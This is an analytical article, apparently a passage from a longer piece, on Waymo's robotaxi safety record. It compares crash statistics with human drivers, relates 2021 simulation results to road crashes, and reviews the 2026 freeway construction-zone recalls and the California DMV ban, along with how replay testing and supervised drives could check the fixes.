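The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS judged that a human driver would have had to report 64 of the cars' many minor contacts to the police. This was 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

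Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results are compatible because the IIHS data end in 2024 and include crashes without injuries. The figure for any one city is also uncertain, since there were only 64 crashes across all four.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that its benchmark comes from the same places and kinds of road. That makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the result holds on other roads. Waymo also concedes that it cannot adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

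Another objection is that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo points to a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models. Critics have also asked whether the cars have fewer injuries only because they often drive empty. Waymo answers that its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a measure that does not depend on how many people were in the car.

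A certifier would also be concerned that the record combines all the software versions Waymo has used without a driver, while an approval concerns the version about to go on the road. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

### What the simulations anticipated

The simulated crashes in Chandler and the injury crashes on the road can be compared by type:

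| Type of crash | Avoided in the 2021 simulations | Injury crashes on the road, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| At junctions | 53 of 57 | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% fewer |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 2 of 5 | 48% fewer |

The simulation and the road record show a similar pattern. In simulation, the software could do nothing when another vehicle hit the car from behind, and on the road these rear-end crashes make up almost half of the cars' injury crashes. The match is encouraging, but an engineer could have predicted much of it without a simulator, because a car that stops at red lights and is never driven drunk will avoid many crashes at junctions and can still be hit while waiting at one.

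The software avoided 82% of the simulated crashes in which it was the responder, and the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes. The match is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The first is a share of situations that had already become dangerous, while the second also depends on how often the cars get into danger.

A stricter test would compare the crash rate predicted before a service began with the rate observed afterward. Waymo estimates collision rates in what it calls simulated deployments, which run the software through large amounts of recorded or supervised driving. If Waymo published those estimates for each software version, others could make this comparison.

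### Failures in service

Some failures on the road barely affect these averages. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December, which for a driverless car can mean a software update. The Austin school district reported further violations after the November update.

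Freeway closures caused a longer series of problems. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV said three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. It also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic.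 The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company also paused freeway driving in its other markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides.

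Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*):

| Problem | What happened | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered a closed lane and could continue driving in it | Still in development |
| Police directing traffic by hand | Cars did not stay stopped when signalled to | One report says Waymo had already sent out an update |

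*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the filing lists 11 entries into closed lanes. Statements quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describe the circumstances as unusual. That description is hard to assess without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Eleven entries would be a serious fault rate over 1,000 closures, but a much less serious one over a million.

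The public record does not show whether Waymo had simulated any of these situations before the failures or how it tested any fix, so we cannot conclude that the simulator missed them. Waymo may never have simulated these closures, or it may have simulated them with cones and signs that its software recognised more easily than the real ones. Or it may have seen the failure in simulation and judged it rare enough to accept.

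The published studies do not settle the question. The Chandler crashes all happened on roads with speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less, and the 2022 tests covered services that did not use freeways. Those tests also concerned surprising actions by other road users, which a lane closed by cones does not involve.

### A good average with a systematic fault

The crash record and the recalls are compatible. Suppose the car meets one unusual kind of closure once every million miles, drives into it every time, and injures someone in one of every 100 such entries. In 271 million miles, it would make 271 wrong entries and have about three extra injury crashes. The 82% reduction would shrink by about a quarter of a percentage point, far less than its statistical uncertainty. The actual entries on Highway 101 caused no collision, so they would not appear in the crash figures, and the human benchmark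 does not include freeways.

Waymo's average safety record offers little reassurance to road workers in a coned-off area. Human drivers who enter a closure by mistake usually do so for different reasons, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one can recur in others wherever the conditions are the same.

Shared software also makes the fault easier to correct. After an incident, Waymo has the car's sensor recordings, and according to Kusano and colleagues, it adds dangerous situations from the road to its tests. For a closed lane, engineers would first run the old software on the recording. If the simulated car enters the lane again, the simulation has reproduced the failure. They can then run the new software, move the cones, change the light and remove a sign to see whether the fix still works. They also need to test the new software on open roads, because a car that stops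 at every stray cone on a freeway creates a new danger.

Replaying a recorded failure with new software is much easier than predicting an unknown one, because the real outcome is already known and the recording contains details that nobody would have thought to model. But once the new software steers differently, the recorded images no longer match what the car would see. A generative simulator then has to generate the missing images, so its accuracy at the cones matters again.

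Variations of old incidents also closely resemble those incidents. If engineers make 1,000 versions of each of the 11 entries, they have 11,000 tests but only 11 original closures. The recalls in June and November may illustrate this limit. The first concerned closed ramps and the second concerned closed lanes, so a fix that worked perfectly on the ramps might not have helped in the lanes.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo could use replays to show the DMV that its new software handles the known incidents. To learn how the software handles other closures, the DMV could ask for supervised drives past real ones. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a wrong entry would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided Waymo did not choose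 the easy ones. A fleet that passes thousands of closures could still make dozens of wrong entries at a rate just under 1%, so the DMV might reasonably ask for more drives.
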